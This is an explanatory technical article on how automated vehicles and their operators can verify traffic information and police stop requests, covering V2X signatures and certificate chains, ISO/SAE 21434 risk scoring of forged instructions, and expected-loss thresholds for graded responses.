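# Verifying traffic information and police stop requests received by automated vehicles

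## What an automated vehicle is told from outside, and what it means to verify it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that an automated driving system (ADS) can drive without a human driver. The ADS is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within its approved conditions, such as a particular city or kind of weather. Its cameras, radar and laser scanners supply most of the information it needs, and the rest comes from other people and machines. Road agencies and roadside equipment send traffic information, meaning any message about road conditions or rules, such as signal timing, closures, speed limits or congestion. Police send stop requests by lights, siren, gesture, voice, telephone or data message. Verifying either kind of message means establishing, before the vehicle acts on it, whether the vehicle should do so.

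In this example, a driverless taxi is carrying one passenger across a city at night. As it nears a junction, a radio unit on the signal pole broadcasts that the light will stay green for six more seconds, and the ADS maintains the taxi's speed. A minute later, the operator's servers relay a notice that a bridge on the route has closed, and the ADS plans a detour. On the detour, a car with flashing red and blue lights comes up behind the taxi. As the taxi slows, someone phones the remote operations centre, the staffed facility that advises, supervises or assists the fleet. The caller gives a name and badge number and asks staff to keep the taxi where it is, saying that the passenger is a suspect.

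Any of the four messages could be genuine or fake, but some are much harder to fake than others. Someone could fake the lights with a light bar from a shop, but faking the radio message would require a stolen secret key or access to the roadside equipment, provided the vehicle checks the message properly.

Each part of the trip has a counterpart on American roads. Utah DOT's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified CIs* (2026) describes "connected intersections", which broadcast signal timing, a map of the lanes and a correction for satellite positioning. The signal-timing message gives the current and upcoming state of the lights, according to the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2022), a research programme of road agencies. In Johns's *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (2026), Scott Moura of UC Berkeley explains how agencies with highway works feed data into exchanges that connect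 to vehicles. As for the telephone, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles. It kept a US team mainly for events such as police encounters, collisions and towing.

### The channels

| Message | Sender | Medium | Can it carry cryptographic proof? | Who acts on it |
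|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal timing | Roadside unit, with data from the signal controller | Short-range radio | Yes | Vehicle |
| Lane map, positioning correction | Map server or correction service, through the roadside unit | Short-range radio | Yes | Vehicle |
| Position and speed of nearby traffic | Other vehicles | Short-range radio | Yes | Vehicle |
| Closures, roadworks, congestion | Road agencies, map companies | Internet, through one or more servers | Yes, but proof of the last server does not cover the original report | Operator's servers, then the vehicle |
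| Cones, signs, barriers | Road crew | Sight | No | Vehicle |
| Lights and siren | Police vehicle | Light and sound | No | Vehicle |
| Gesture or spoken order | Officer on foot | Sight and sound | No | Vehicle, sometimes with help from the remote operations centre |
| Telephone request | Caller who claims to be police | Telephone | An ordinary call carries no proof that the caller is police | Operator |
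| Electronic stop command | Police computer system | Data link | Yes, if its designers build it in | Vehicle or operator |

The same information can reach a vehicle through more than one of the channels in the table. ISO/TC 204's *A Beginner's Guide to Intelligent Transportation System (ITS) Cybersecurity* lists work zone alerts and changing speed limits among the things that roadside units relay, so a taxi that learns of roadworks from a server may also learn of them by radio and by detecting the cones.

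The US Justice Department's COPS Office (2025) describes a white paper that sorts these communications differently. It separates direct interactions, such as a responder reaching into a vehicle, from indirect ones, such as hand signals and sirens, and from exchanges of documents. That division suits officer training, but the table's column on proof matters more for verification. Awkwardly, the messages that can carry proof are mostly routine traffic information, and the police stop requests in everyday use cannot carry any.

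The last column matters because a vehicle and a human agent can be deceived in different ways. Axios reports that Waymo's remote assistants do not drive the cars but answer requests for guidance from the driving system. The company can also disable a car. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that it did so to a taxi in which two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting. A police officer scanned a code on the car's side to reach the company and got in about 30 seconds later. While in contact with Waymo's staff, the officer switched off the automated driving and drove the car into a garage. Someone who convinced the staff under a false name might be able to have a car stopped or take over driving it.

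### Five questions

The word "authentic" is too broad to be useful here. Whether the taxi should rely on its six seconds of green, or the staff should rely on the telephone caller, depends on five separate questions, and a message can pass the test for one but fail the test for another.

Verifying a message's origin means checking who sent it. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey) calls this data origin authentication and defines it as "the corroboration that the source of data received is as claimed". A telephone request can fail this check even if it arrives exactly as the caller spoke it. For example, the Culver City Police Department (2024) in California posted a training bulletin on its public website that includes the number emergency responders call to have a Waymo's autonomous mode disabled. Anyone can read the bulletin and call the number, so a call on that line is very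 weak evidence that the caller is a responder.

Integrity is the question of whether anybody altered the message on its way. A vehicle can identify the sender correctly and still receive false data. SAE International's *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2026), a draft recommended practice, describes how a signal-timing message travels at American junctions. The signal controller, the computer that runs the lights, sends the data to a roadside unit, which adds a digital signature and broadcasts the result. An attacker who gets between the two devices can change the data before it is signed. The roadside unit then signs the altered data, and every passing vehicle finds the signature valid. The draft's remedy is to secure the link between the controller and the roadside unit so that the pair can count as one device. Lane maps do not have this problem because the server that produces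 them also signs them.

A message is fresh if it is current and meant for the place where the vehicle receives it. In a replay attack, an attacker records a genuine green-light message and broadcasts it again ten minutes later or two streets away. The signature is still valid because the message hasn't been changed. The vehicle can detect the replay only by checking the time and location in the message, which requires an accurate clock and an accurate position. Similar failures can happen without an attacker. SAE International lists a faulty clock chip in the roadside unit among the causes of wrong signal messages.

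Authority concerns whether a sender may give a particular order. Ordinary cars in the American V2X system (vehicle-to-everything communication, the exchange of messages between vehicles, roadside equipment and networks) sign reports of their own position and speed. If a car's owner made it sign a signal-timing message instead, a receiver could confirm that the message was unaltered, half a second old and from an approved device. The receiver should still discard it, because ordinary cars have no authority to send signal timings. Authority also changes with circumstances. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that police officers may overrule traffic signals. A genuine green light therefore no longer gives an automated taxi the right to proceed once an officer in the junction holds up a hand.

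An authorised sender can still send false information. A roadside unit authorised to send signal timing, for example, may broadcast green to two streams of traffic that cross each other. The Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2022), in a companion brief on certificates, gives conflicting signals as an example of misbehaviour that a receiver should report, along with a car that reports a speed of 150 miles an hour. More ordinary mistakes are harder to spot. In SAE International's sample threat analysis, agency staff enter wrong or outdated map data, which the server would then sign like any other. The entry for this mistake reads "Attack risk is low, no mitigation", which leaves only the general input checks listed one level up. The draft defines trustworthiness as freedom from improper alteration, and notes that a broader definition could include being correct. Carmakers seem to want the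 broader kind. Utah DOT (2024) reports that their concerns about the data from connected intersections have become a barrier to safety applications inside the vehicle.

A warning can also be correct when the person giving it has no authority over traffic, as when a passer-by waves the taxi back from a collapsed bridge.

### Signatures, certificates and chains of trust

Cryptography answers some of these questions very well. A device that wants to sign messages first generates two matching numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. According to LinuxSecurity's *Security Dictionary*, the sender signs with the private key and the receiver verifies with the matching public key.

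To sign a message, the sender first computes a short number from it, called the digest, using a published method that in practice gives a different result if even one character changes. The sender then combines the digest with its private key to produce the digital signature, which it sends with the message. The receiver computes the digest again from the received message and uses the sender's public key to check whether the signature matches it.

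As a small example, suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the digest of the message is 4. The sender raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The receiver raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the digest, so the signature is valid. If somebody had changed the message so that its digest became 5, the receiver would still get 4 from the signature and would reject the message. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key from the public one. Real keys are long enough to make that impractical. V2X devices use different arithmetic, based on elliptic curves, but the sender still signs with the private key and the receiver still checks with the public one.

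A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed these exact data, but not who the holder is. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and label them "traffic signal, Fifth Street". Two companies that do business can exchange public keys in advance, but a car receives messages from thousands of unfamiliar senders a day, and the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study notes that most vehicles also have to stay anonymous to protect their owners' privacy. The solution is a certificate, which is a statement signed by a trusted authority that a public key belongs to a holder with stated permissions. In the United States, a Security Credential Management System issues certificates to approved roadside units and vehicles.

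The authority's own public key must also be certified, so certificates form a chain. Here is a simplified chain for the junction in the trip.

| Certificate | Public key in it | What the holder may do | Who signed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root authority | A | Approve issuing authorities | The root authority itself |
| Issuing authority | B | Issue certificates to roadside units in one state | The root authority, with the private key that matches A |
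| Roadside unit | C | Sign signal-timing messages at this junction, this week | The issuing authority, with the private key that matches B |

The taxi receives the signal-timing message and the roadside unit's certificate. It uses key C to check the signature on the message, key B to check the certificate that contains C, and key A to check the certificate that contains B. Key A belongs to the root authority, which signed its own certificate. Anybody could do that, so the signature gives the taxi no reason to trust A. The taxi relies on A because its manufacturer installed a copy before the car left the factory. Engineers call a key trusted in this way a trust anchor.

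An impostor can make a key D and write a certificate for it, but he cannot sign that certificate as the issuing authority without the private key that matches B, so the taxi's second check fails. If he steals the roadside unit's own private key, every signature passes. Short certificate lifetimes limit this damage. The Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study gives a validity of one week, after which devices need new certificates. The issuing system can also circulate a revocation list of devices that others should ignore.

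The taxi has to check the contents of the certificates as well as the signatures. Validity dates and a permitted region help it judge whether a message is fresh, but it also needs the time in the message itself to catch a quick replay. The list of services the holder may provide shows the sender's authority and lets the taxi reject signal timing signed by a car, but nothing in the certificate chain shows whether a message is true.

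How far a certificate can be trusted also depends on what someone checked before it was issued. Under the procedure in SAE International's draft, a road operator documents the security of its network, and a "point of certification" assesses the documents before the operator applies for certificates. In the present version, the road operator is its own point of certification, and the draft calls the outcome "in effect a self-declaration".

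### Two errors

Whatever checks a designer chooses, the vehicle can still make two kinds of error. It can obey a forged instruction, meaning one made to look as if it came from a source that did not send it, or it can ignore a genuine one. The first kind also includes acting on a replayed or false message. A tester would measure the first as a share of all forgeries sent and the second as a share of all genuine instructions, so a good score on one does not imply a good score on the other. For example, a vehicle that obeyed every instruction would never ignore a real police officer, but it would also obey every forgery.

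People can forge traffic instructions without a computer. In Denver, a man has been stopping Waymo taxis by pulling his Toyota in front of them, setting out orange cones and throwing eggs. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, explains that the cars treat the cones as the edge of a no-go zone, so they stay put. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports around 30 eggings since September 2026. The Toyota alone would stop any car, but the cones are a forged road closure. Human drivers fall for forgeries too. Carscoops' *Fake Cop Pulls Over Tesla, Then Calls Real Cops On Himself* (2026) describes an impostor who made a traffic stop.

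The same company's cars have also ignored genuine closures. A San Francisco passenger told Johns that his taxi drove through the cones of a highway construction zone and sped up while a highway patrol car chased it and someone shouted "Stop Waymo". Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports at least 13 incidents of Waymo taxis driving onto closed highways, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Automated vehicles have sometimes failed to respond correctly to police. Police1 describes a Waymo taxi that drove through a Los Angeles junction blocked by police cars with their lights and sirens on, while officers held a suspect at gunpoint. Tandon and colleagues list an automated vehicle that "drove away from police officers during a vehicle stop".

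These cases did not all have the same cause, and better verification would not have prevented them all. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, attributes the construction-zone defect to an ADS that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Neither cause involves verifying who put out the cones. But verification can itself make a vehicle disregard correct information. If a road agency lets a roadside unit's certificate expire, the unit may keep broadcasting correct signal timing, but a vehicle that follows the rules will discard every message.

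## Deciding how much proof each instruction needs

A stricter check lets fewer forgeries through, but it also rejects more genuine instructions. How strict to be depends on how much harm each error would do. A needless detour delays a taxi by a few minutes, but an operator that stops every taxi in a city because of a forged order can trap ambulances behind them.

Carmakers already have a procedure for ranking such harms, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). It comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, and UN Regulation No. 155 requires a risk assessment of the vehicle for type approval. Designers can use TARA to find the forgeries that most need guarding against, but they need a separate calculation to work out how sure a vehicle should be before it obeys an instruction.

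### Threat analysis and risk assessment

The analyst first writes down the harm that a forged instruction would cause. As Breier and Hou explain in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), the standard has four categories of harm (safety, financial, operational and privacy) and four impact levels, from negligible to severe. The analyst then lists the routes an attacker could take and rates the feasibility of each from very low to high. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. Finally, the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. If it accepts a risk because of an assumption, it records the assumption so that staff can notice when it stops being true.

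Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce the standard's example matrix:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the standard's worked example, an attacker breaks into the navigation computer over Bluetooth and sends a false "lamp off" signal that turns off the headlamps, and the car hits a tree in the dark. The impact is severe and the attack's feasibility is medium, so the risk value is 4.

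To rate feasibility, the analyst can add up points for five things the attacker needs. Breier and Hou list the standard's example values:

| What the attacker needs | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
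| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

More points mean a harder attack. A total of up to 13 counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and anything above that as very low. The standard also has a quicker method, in which any attack over a network counts as high and any attack that needs physical access counts as very low. The quicker method is little help here, because an order to halt the fleet would get the same rating with or without a digital signature.

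### A false congestion report and a false fleet halt

Suppose someone fakes a traffic jam to make automated taxis leave a main road. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) rates a traffic jam as moderate damage and an accident as catastrophic. In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues simulated a similar attack from a hijacked roadside unit beside a two-lane motorway. The unit broadcast progressively lower speed limits for 90 minutes, ending at 30 miles an hour, and then announced a false lane closure for another 30 minutes. With automated vehicles making up 60% of the traffic, the average speed within the unit's one-kilometre range was 58% of normal, which the researchers rate as moderate. Over a three-kilometre stretch it was 79%, which they rate as negligible, so the result depends partly on how much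 road the analyst counts. They also assumed that every automated vehicle obeyed. A moderate rating therefore seems reasonable for the false jam.

The second case is a forged order for every taxi in the fleet to stop. The impact would be severe, mainly because the stopped cars would block roads that other people need in an emergency. Individual driverless cars already obstruct emergency services, and *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) describes a federal crackdown on them.

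The table below gives illustrative scores for some of the attacker's routes.

| Forged instruction | Attacker's route | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion report | Sends false reports to a public traffic service | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | High |
| Congestion report | Takes over a roadside unit | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 21 | Low |
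| Fleet halt | Uses a former employee's login that nobody cancelled | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 | High |
| Fleet halt | Tricks a dispatcher out of a password | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Fleet halt | Steals the operator's signing key | 17 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 44 | Very low |

An attacker can pick the easiest route, so the analyst uses the highest feasibility in each group. The congestion report has moderate impact and high feasibility, which gives a risk of 3. The fleet halt scores 5, the maximum. Both kinds of attack have precedents among the 27 incidents and demonstrations that Fowler and Maple (2022) collected in *Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments*. In 2007, false traffic messages reached navigation systems through a data service carried on FM radio. In 2010, a former employee remotely disabled multiple vehicles.

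For the congestion report, the cheapest control is to limit how cars respond to it. The operator can use the report only to change routes, compare it with the speeds of its own cars on that road, and divert only a few cars until its cars confirm the jam. These measures don't make a report harder to forge, but they reduce the impact to negligible and the risk to 1.

A digital signature alone would do little to protect the fleet halt, because the operator's system would sign whatever a logged-in dispatcher sent. Attackers often bypass cryptography. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components and found that seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, while four attacked a cryptographic computation. Requiring a second person to confirm the order separately would be a better control. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*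 (2023) rates an attack by its most feasible step if the attacker needs only one of the steps, and by its least feasible step if he needs all of them. If fooling the second person has low feasibility, the risk falls from 5 to 3. Limiting each order to one district might also reduce the impact from severe to major, and the risk to 2. These gains disappear if one administrator's account can both send and confirm the order.

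### What the ratings miss

A TARA under ISO/SAE 21434 mainly assesses harm to a single vehicle and its surroundings, as Jayaratne and colleagues point out, so it can easily miss the difference between stopping one taxi and stopping thousands. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) argues more broadly that existing TARA frameworks, designed for conventional vehicles, fall short at higher levels of automation.

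Fowler and Maple suggest including the number of affected vehicles in the impact rating. On their example scale for Britain, an attack on a million vehicles or more is severe and one on fewer than 25,000 is negligible. An attack on all of Waymo's 3,000 or so taxis would therefore count as negligible, which can't be right for a fleet concentrated in a few cities. Even two or three stopped cars can disrupt a busy motorway. Jayaratne and colleagues simulated the M25, London's orbital motorway, and disabled one, two or three cars in separate lanes of a four-lane stretch during the afternoon peak. Over the next hour, the average speed on the three kilometres behind them was 97% of normal with one car disabled, 67% with two and 44% with three.

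Other scoring systems count the affected users but give them little weight. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) averages five scores, one of which is for affected users. A fake message between vehicles gets the top mark of 4 for affected users and a spoofed sensor inside one car gets 1, but their overall scores are 3.2 and 3.0.

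Two careful teams can also rate the same attack differently. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) uses nearly the same points as the standard's example but treats only totals up to 9 as high feasibility, so the dispatcher's stolen password, at 11 points, would drop to medium. Marques and colleagues rescored the headlamp attack with data from a public catalogue of attack methods and got a risk of 3 instead of 4.

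Ratings can also go out of date quickly. Breier and Hou score an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a chip's start-up check. The attack scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first attacker, who needs months to develop the method, but 11 (high feasibility) for someone who follows the published method on their own unit. Breier and Hou propose giving hardware no credit for its resistance until there is evidence of it. A designer who rates the feasibility of stealing the signing key as very low should have more evidence than a supplier's assurance that the key is in a secure chip.

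### The decision threshold

The fleet halt ranks above the congestion report in TARA, but a vehicle or its operator still has to decide whether to obey a particular order. Let p be the probability that the order is genuine, given the check results. Let L_obey be the loss from obeying a forged order and L_ignore the loss from ignoring a genuine one. This simple version assumes that correct decisions cause no loss.

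Obeying causes a loss only if the order is forged, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_obey. Ignoring causes a loss only if the order is genuine, so the expected loss is p × L_ignore. Obeying is the better choice when

(1 − p) × L_obey < p × L_ignore,

which rearranges to

p > L_obey / (L_obey + L_ignore).

Suppose a car receives a police stop request, and that pulling over for an impostor causes 1 unit of harm while ignoring a real officer causes 20. The car should pull over if the probability that the request is genuine is above 1 / 21, or about 5%, even if the request is probably fake. Now suppose that obeying a forged fleet-wide halt causes 1,000 units of harm and ignoring a genuine one still causes 20. The threshold rises to 1,000 / 1,020, or about 98%.

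Only the ratio of the two losses matters, and it can also be used to work out how strong the evidence must be. For the fleet halt, the odds that the order is genuine must be at least 50 to 1. Suppose one such order in ten is genuine, so the odds before any checks are 1 to 9. The operator then needs evidence that a genuine sender is 450 times as likely as a forger to produce. A caller's badge number is much weaker evidence, since an impostor can read one out too. If a genuine caller is twice as likely as an impostor to give a convincing number, the odds rise to 2 to 9 and p to 18%, which is more than enough to pull over one car but far too low to halt the fleet. A signature that only one forger in a thousand could produce would raise p to 99%.

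### Attackers who choose their moment

The formula works best when p is a stable frequency, as it might be for a faulty sensor, but forgeries don't arrive at a steady rate. An operator may have received 999 genuine orders and one forgery through a channel, but once an attacker learns how to use it, the next ten orders could all be forged. An attacker who succeeds also has a reason to repeat the attack, as the man with the traffic cones in Denver did.

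The attacker can also choose when to strike. A false halt might cause a loss of 1,000 units on an average day but 10,000 during an evacuation, which would raise the threshold to 99.8%. A designer should therefore base L_obey on a bad day. Past frequency is a poor guide to p, and it is safer to estimate how many of the people who might want to forge the order could pass the check. The feasibility scores help with this estimate but don't translate directly into probabilities.

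One forged message can also reach many vehicles at once. If a broadcast tells 3,000 taxis to pull over, and each applies the 5% threshold for a single car and stops, the result is a fleet-wide halt, which should have required 98%. In a similar incident in 2023, forged radio signals stopped trains in Poland. The losses have to be counted per message, but a taxi can't do this alone because it can't detect which other vehicles received the order. The operator's servers can count how many cars are responding to the same order and apply the higher threshold once there are more than a handful.

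Setting the losses is also partly a policy decision. A passenger bears most of the harm when an impostor stops the car, while an officer or other road users bear it when the car ignores a real order. Engineers can measure some of these harms but have no special authority to weigh one person's safety against another's.

### Graded responses

A vehicle has many options between carrying on and stopping immediately, and each needs a different amount of proof. The losses below are again illustrative.

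| Response | L_obey | L_ignore | Threshold | Proof it should require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.2 | 20 | 1% | Any plausible sign, such as a siren, a cone or an unsigned warning |
| Reroute | 0.5 | 5 | 9% | A report from a known source that doesn't conflict with what the fleet's own cars observe |
| Pull over where safe | 1 | 20 | 5% | Police lights and siren behind the car, or an officer's gesture |
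| Stop in lane | 20 | 20 | 50% | An officer or police car blocking the way, or a signed order for that place and time |
| Unlock doors | 60 | 20 | 75% | A responder visible at the car, and confirmation through a contact that the operator already holds |
| Halt the fleet | 1,000 | 20 | 98% | A valid signature from an authorised sender, and separate confirmation by a second person |

The proof requirement applies only to instructions the car receives. If its own sensors detect a person or a wall in its path, the car should brake without waiting for authorization.

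Thresholds should also change with the situation. In Los Angeles, firefighters opened the door of a robotaxi to ask a passenger who had been dozing if he was all right, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026). If he had been unconscious, he could have died behind a locked door. If L_ignore rises from 20 to 600 because the passenger doesn't respond, the threshold for unlocking falls from 75% to 9%. An attacker could claim that the passenger is ill to get the door unlocked, so the operator should check the cabin camera instead of relying on the caller.

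A real restriction on a whole fleet may leave plenty of time to check it. In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways. Thompson (2026), in *Self-Driving Car Firm Halts Rides After Vehicles Go Rogue*, reports that the company then extended the restriction to the rest of the country. Its cars kept working, mainly on local roads. An operator that receives a fleet-wide order can often limit its effect by keeping cars out of one area or letting them finish their trips while staff check whether the order is genuine.

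Stopping can be dangerous, even when an ADS does it because it doubts an instruction. Engineers call the stable stopped state that an ADS reaches when it cannot or should not continue a "minimal risk condition", a term that allows for some remaining risk. In another of Jayaratne and colleagues' simulations, a hacked car braked hard to an unnecessary stop on a busy 70-mile-an-hour motorway, causing a pile-up of six collisions that involved six more vehicles. The researchers rate the injuries in two of the seven vehicles as severe and in four as major. Those ratings are probably too high. The researchers give each car in the first collision a change in speed of 92 kilometres an hour, but by their own formula the two changes should add up to 92. Cars of equal weight would each change speed by 46 kilometres an hour, which falls in the researchers' moderate class.

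Even a gentle stop can do harm. *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*, a Motor1 report, describes a woman stuck behind two stationary Waymo taxis for 50 minutes, until she called the police. Waymo's taxis also held up traffic during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A stop on a railway crossing or in a tunnel would be worse, and a passenger who stops for an impostor on an empty road may be in more danger than one who keeps moving. "Pull over where safe" therefore needs much less proof than "stop in lane".

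### Obey first, or verify first?

Designers still have to choose what a car does in the seconds or minutes before it has verified a stop request. It could pull over at once and verify the request while stopped, or keep driving until someone confirms it.

The case for obeying before verifying is that real orders are often urgent and an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway while officers cleared debris. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how a driverless taxi edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars until officers closed it. A car that waited for confirmation before joining the queue could have driven into the debris or the people clearing it. Ignoring such orders also has consequences for the operator. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*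 that Waymo issued a recall that month over how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and junctions under manual control. Officers may also think a car that drives on for two minutes is fleeing.

The case for verifying first is that the stop may be all the attacker wants. A robber with a flashing light doesn't need the car to unlock its doors if he can break a window. Checking his identity afterwards doesn't help the passenger, who can't drive away. If every flashing light stops a driverless car, such lights also become more useful to criminals, and the share of genuine stops may fall. If a fake order went to the whole fleet, stopping first would do most of the damage before the check began.

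The threshold formula can be adapted to this choice. If the check is reliable, verifying first causes no loss when the order is forged, but it makes a genuine officer wait, which causes a loss L_delay. The car should act at once only when p exceeds L_obey / (L_obey + L_delay). If the loss is 5 units for a delay and 1 for a needless stop, the threshold is 17%, and a marked police car with its siren on should easily pass it. On a deserted road at night, where the loss from stopping for an impostor might be 30, the threshold rises to 86%. For a fleet halt with a two-minute check that causes a loss of 2 units, it is 99.8%.

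On these numbers, obeying first is right for most roadside stops but wrong for any instruction that affects the whole fleet. After pulling over, the car should keep its doors locked and refuse to hand over control until the check is finished, unless there is an emergency. The hardest case is a stop on a deserted road, where the car could slow down, switch on its hazard lights and continue to a busier place while staff call the police. This makes it harder to rob the passenger but may alarm a real officer. A faster check would reduce the conflict because the car would travel less far before the check was finished.

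## Checking signed radio messages from roadside equipment and other vehicles

Signed radio messages are the quickest outside instructions to check. A vehicle with the right certificates can check one in a few milliseconds without contacting anybody. The rules for checking come from IEEE 1609.2, the American standard for securing V2X messages, and its European counterpart, ETSI TS 103 097. The current edition of the European standard, *Security header and certificate formats* (2026), selects from the options in the American standard and adds some rules. It builds on the 2025 edition of IEEE 1609.2, which IEEE lists as an approved draft.

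### Seven checks on one green light

In the earlier example, a roadside unit told a driverless taxi that its light would stay green for six more seconds. The taxi's receiver first parses the message, splitting it into its fields. In IEEE's format, a signed message has a payload (here the signal timing), a header, an identifier for the signer's certificate, and the signature. The header contains a code for the message's application, and it can also give the time and place of signing and an expiry time. If a critical field uses an option that the receiver doesn't recognise, such as a newer hash algorithm, the receiver must treat the message as invalid. Because the receiver parses the message before doing any cryptography, anyone with a transmitter can exploit a bug in the parser.

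The receiver then builds the chain of certificates up to a root it trusts. To save airtime, a sender can replace its certificate with an eight-byte digest, but only receivers that already have the certificate can use it. Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication*, explain that American cars include the full certificate in every fifth message. At ten messages a second, a receiver that has just come into range may wait up to half a second for it. A receiver can also request a missing certificate from nearby devices.

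Every certificate in the chain must be in date, and its permitted region must include the junction. A certificate can define the region as a shape on the map or by country and region codes. Under ETSI's rules, a receiver can conform without recognising any of those codes, as long as it can read the rest of the certificate. A supplier can instead list the codes its product recognises, and a buyer should ask for that list.

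The fourth check compares the application code in the header with the permissions in the certificate, so the receiver can detect signal timing messages signed by a car. An issuing authority can grant only permissions it has itself.

For the fifth check, the receiver compares the message's time and place with its own clock and position. The basic format makes both optional, so this check protects against replay only if a further rule requires senders to include them. ETSI (2024) has conformance tests for the time and place of signing in hazard warnings. The designer must decide how old a message may be. If the limit is half a second, an attacker could repeat a genuine message at the same junction within that time, but the taxi would only receive the same correct information twice. A more capable attacker might fake satellite navigation signals to shift the taxi's clock and position together.

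The receiver also verifies the signature. ETSI approves only one method, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). The signature covers the header as well as the payload, so an attacker can't make an old message look new by changing its timestamp. The signature calculation also includes the signer's certificate, which prevents an attacker from attaching the signature to another certificate for the same key.

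The last check is whether the certificate has been revoked. American receivers consult lists of revoked certificates. ETSI prescribes a revocation method only for the certificates of issuing authorities, not for those that vehicles and roadside units use to sign messages.

A receiver can run these checks in a different order, and it makes sense to start with the comparisons that need little computation. The ADS must not rely on the message until it has passed all of them. The table shows how the checks would deal with various attacks.

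| What the attacker broadcasts | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Signal timing with a homemade certificate | Certificate chain |
| Signal timing signed with a key whose certificate expired last month | Validity period |
| Signal timing signed by a hacked car | Permission |
| A genuine message recorded ten minutes ago | Time |
| A genuine message relayed at once to a junction two streets away | Location |
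| A genuine message with "6 seconds" changed to "16" | Signature |
| A new message signed with a roadside unit's stolen key, after its revocation | Revocation list, if there is one |
| The same message before the revocation | None |

If a faulty roadside unit signs wrong data, its messages also pass every check, so the receiver needs to test separately whether a valid message is true.

### Proving that a vehicle is a police car

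The permission check can also help a police car prove its role. For each application code, a certificate can list more detailed permissions. In Europe's awareness messages, which are routine broadcasts of a vehicle's position and speed, separate permissions let a vehicle identify itself as an emergency vehicle, request right of way or request a free crossing at a traffic light. If the owner of an ordinary car changes its software so that it identifies itself as a police car, receivers can reject the message because the car's certificate lacks the required permission.

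For the taxi with flashing lights behind it, a valid emergency permission would be strong evidence, because an impostor can't get one by buying a light bar. But the permission shows only that the radio belongs to a vehicle that an authority enrolled as an emergency vehicle. The driver could be a thief or an off-duty officer, and an ambulance with the same permission may just need to get past. The European permissions for awareness messages don't include ordering a particular vehicle to stop, so an electronic stop command would need a separate permission. The taxi shouldn't infer anything from a missing certificate, since many police cars have no V2X radio.

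*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the American design, which includes "identification certificates" for vehicles that need to identify themselves, for example to enter a closed road. Roadside equipment was expected to check these certificates, and they were left off the revocation list broadcast to vehicles. If police cars used them to send messages to taxis, a taxi might keep accepting messages from a stolen police radio until the radio's certificates expired, unless the taxi's operator got the revocation data another way. The certificates also make a patrol car easy to track.

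### The American credential system

Brecht and colleagues planned for the Security Credential Management System (SCMS) to handle 300 million vehicles and about 300 billion certificates a year.

A new device first receives an enrolment certificate, which it uses like a passport to request other certificates from a registration authority. The registration authority checks the request and forwards it to a pseudonym certificate authority, which issues the certificates that the device sends with its messages. Roadside units receive a simpler kind because they have no privacy to protect. Intermediate authorities sit above the issuers, along with a root authority, which stays offline when it isn't in use.

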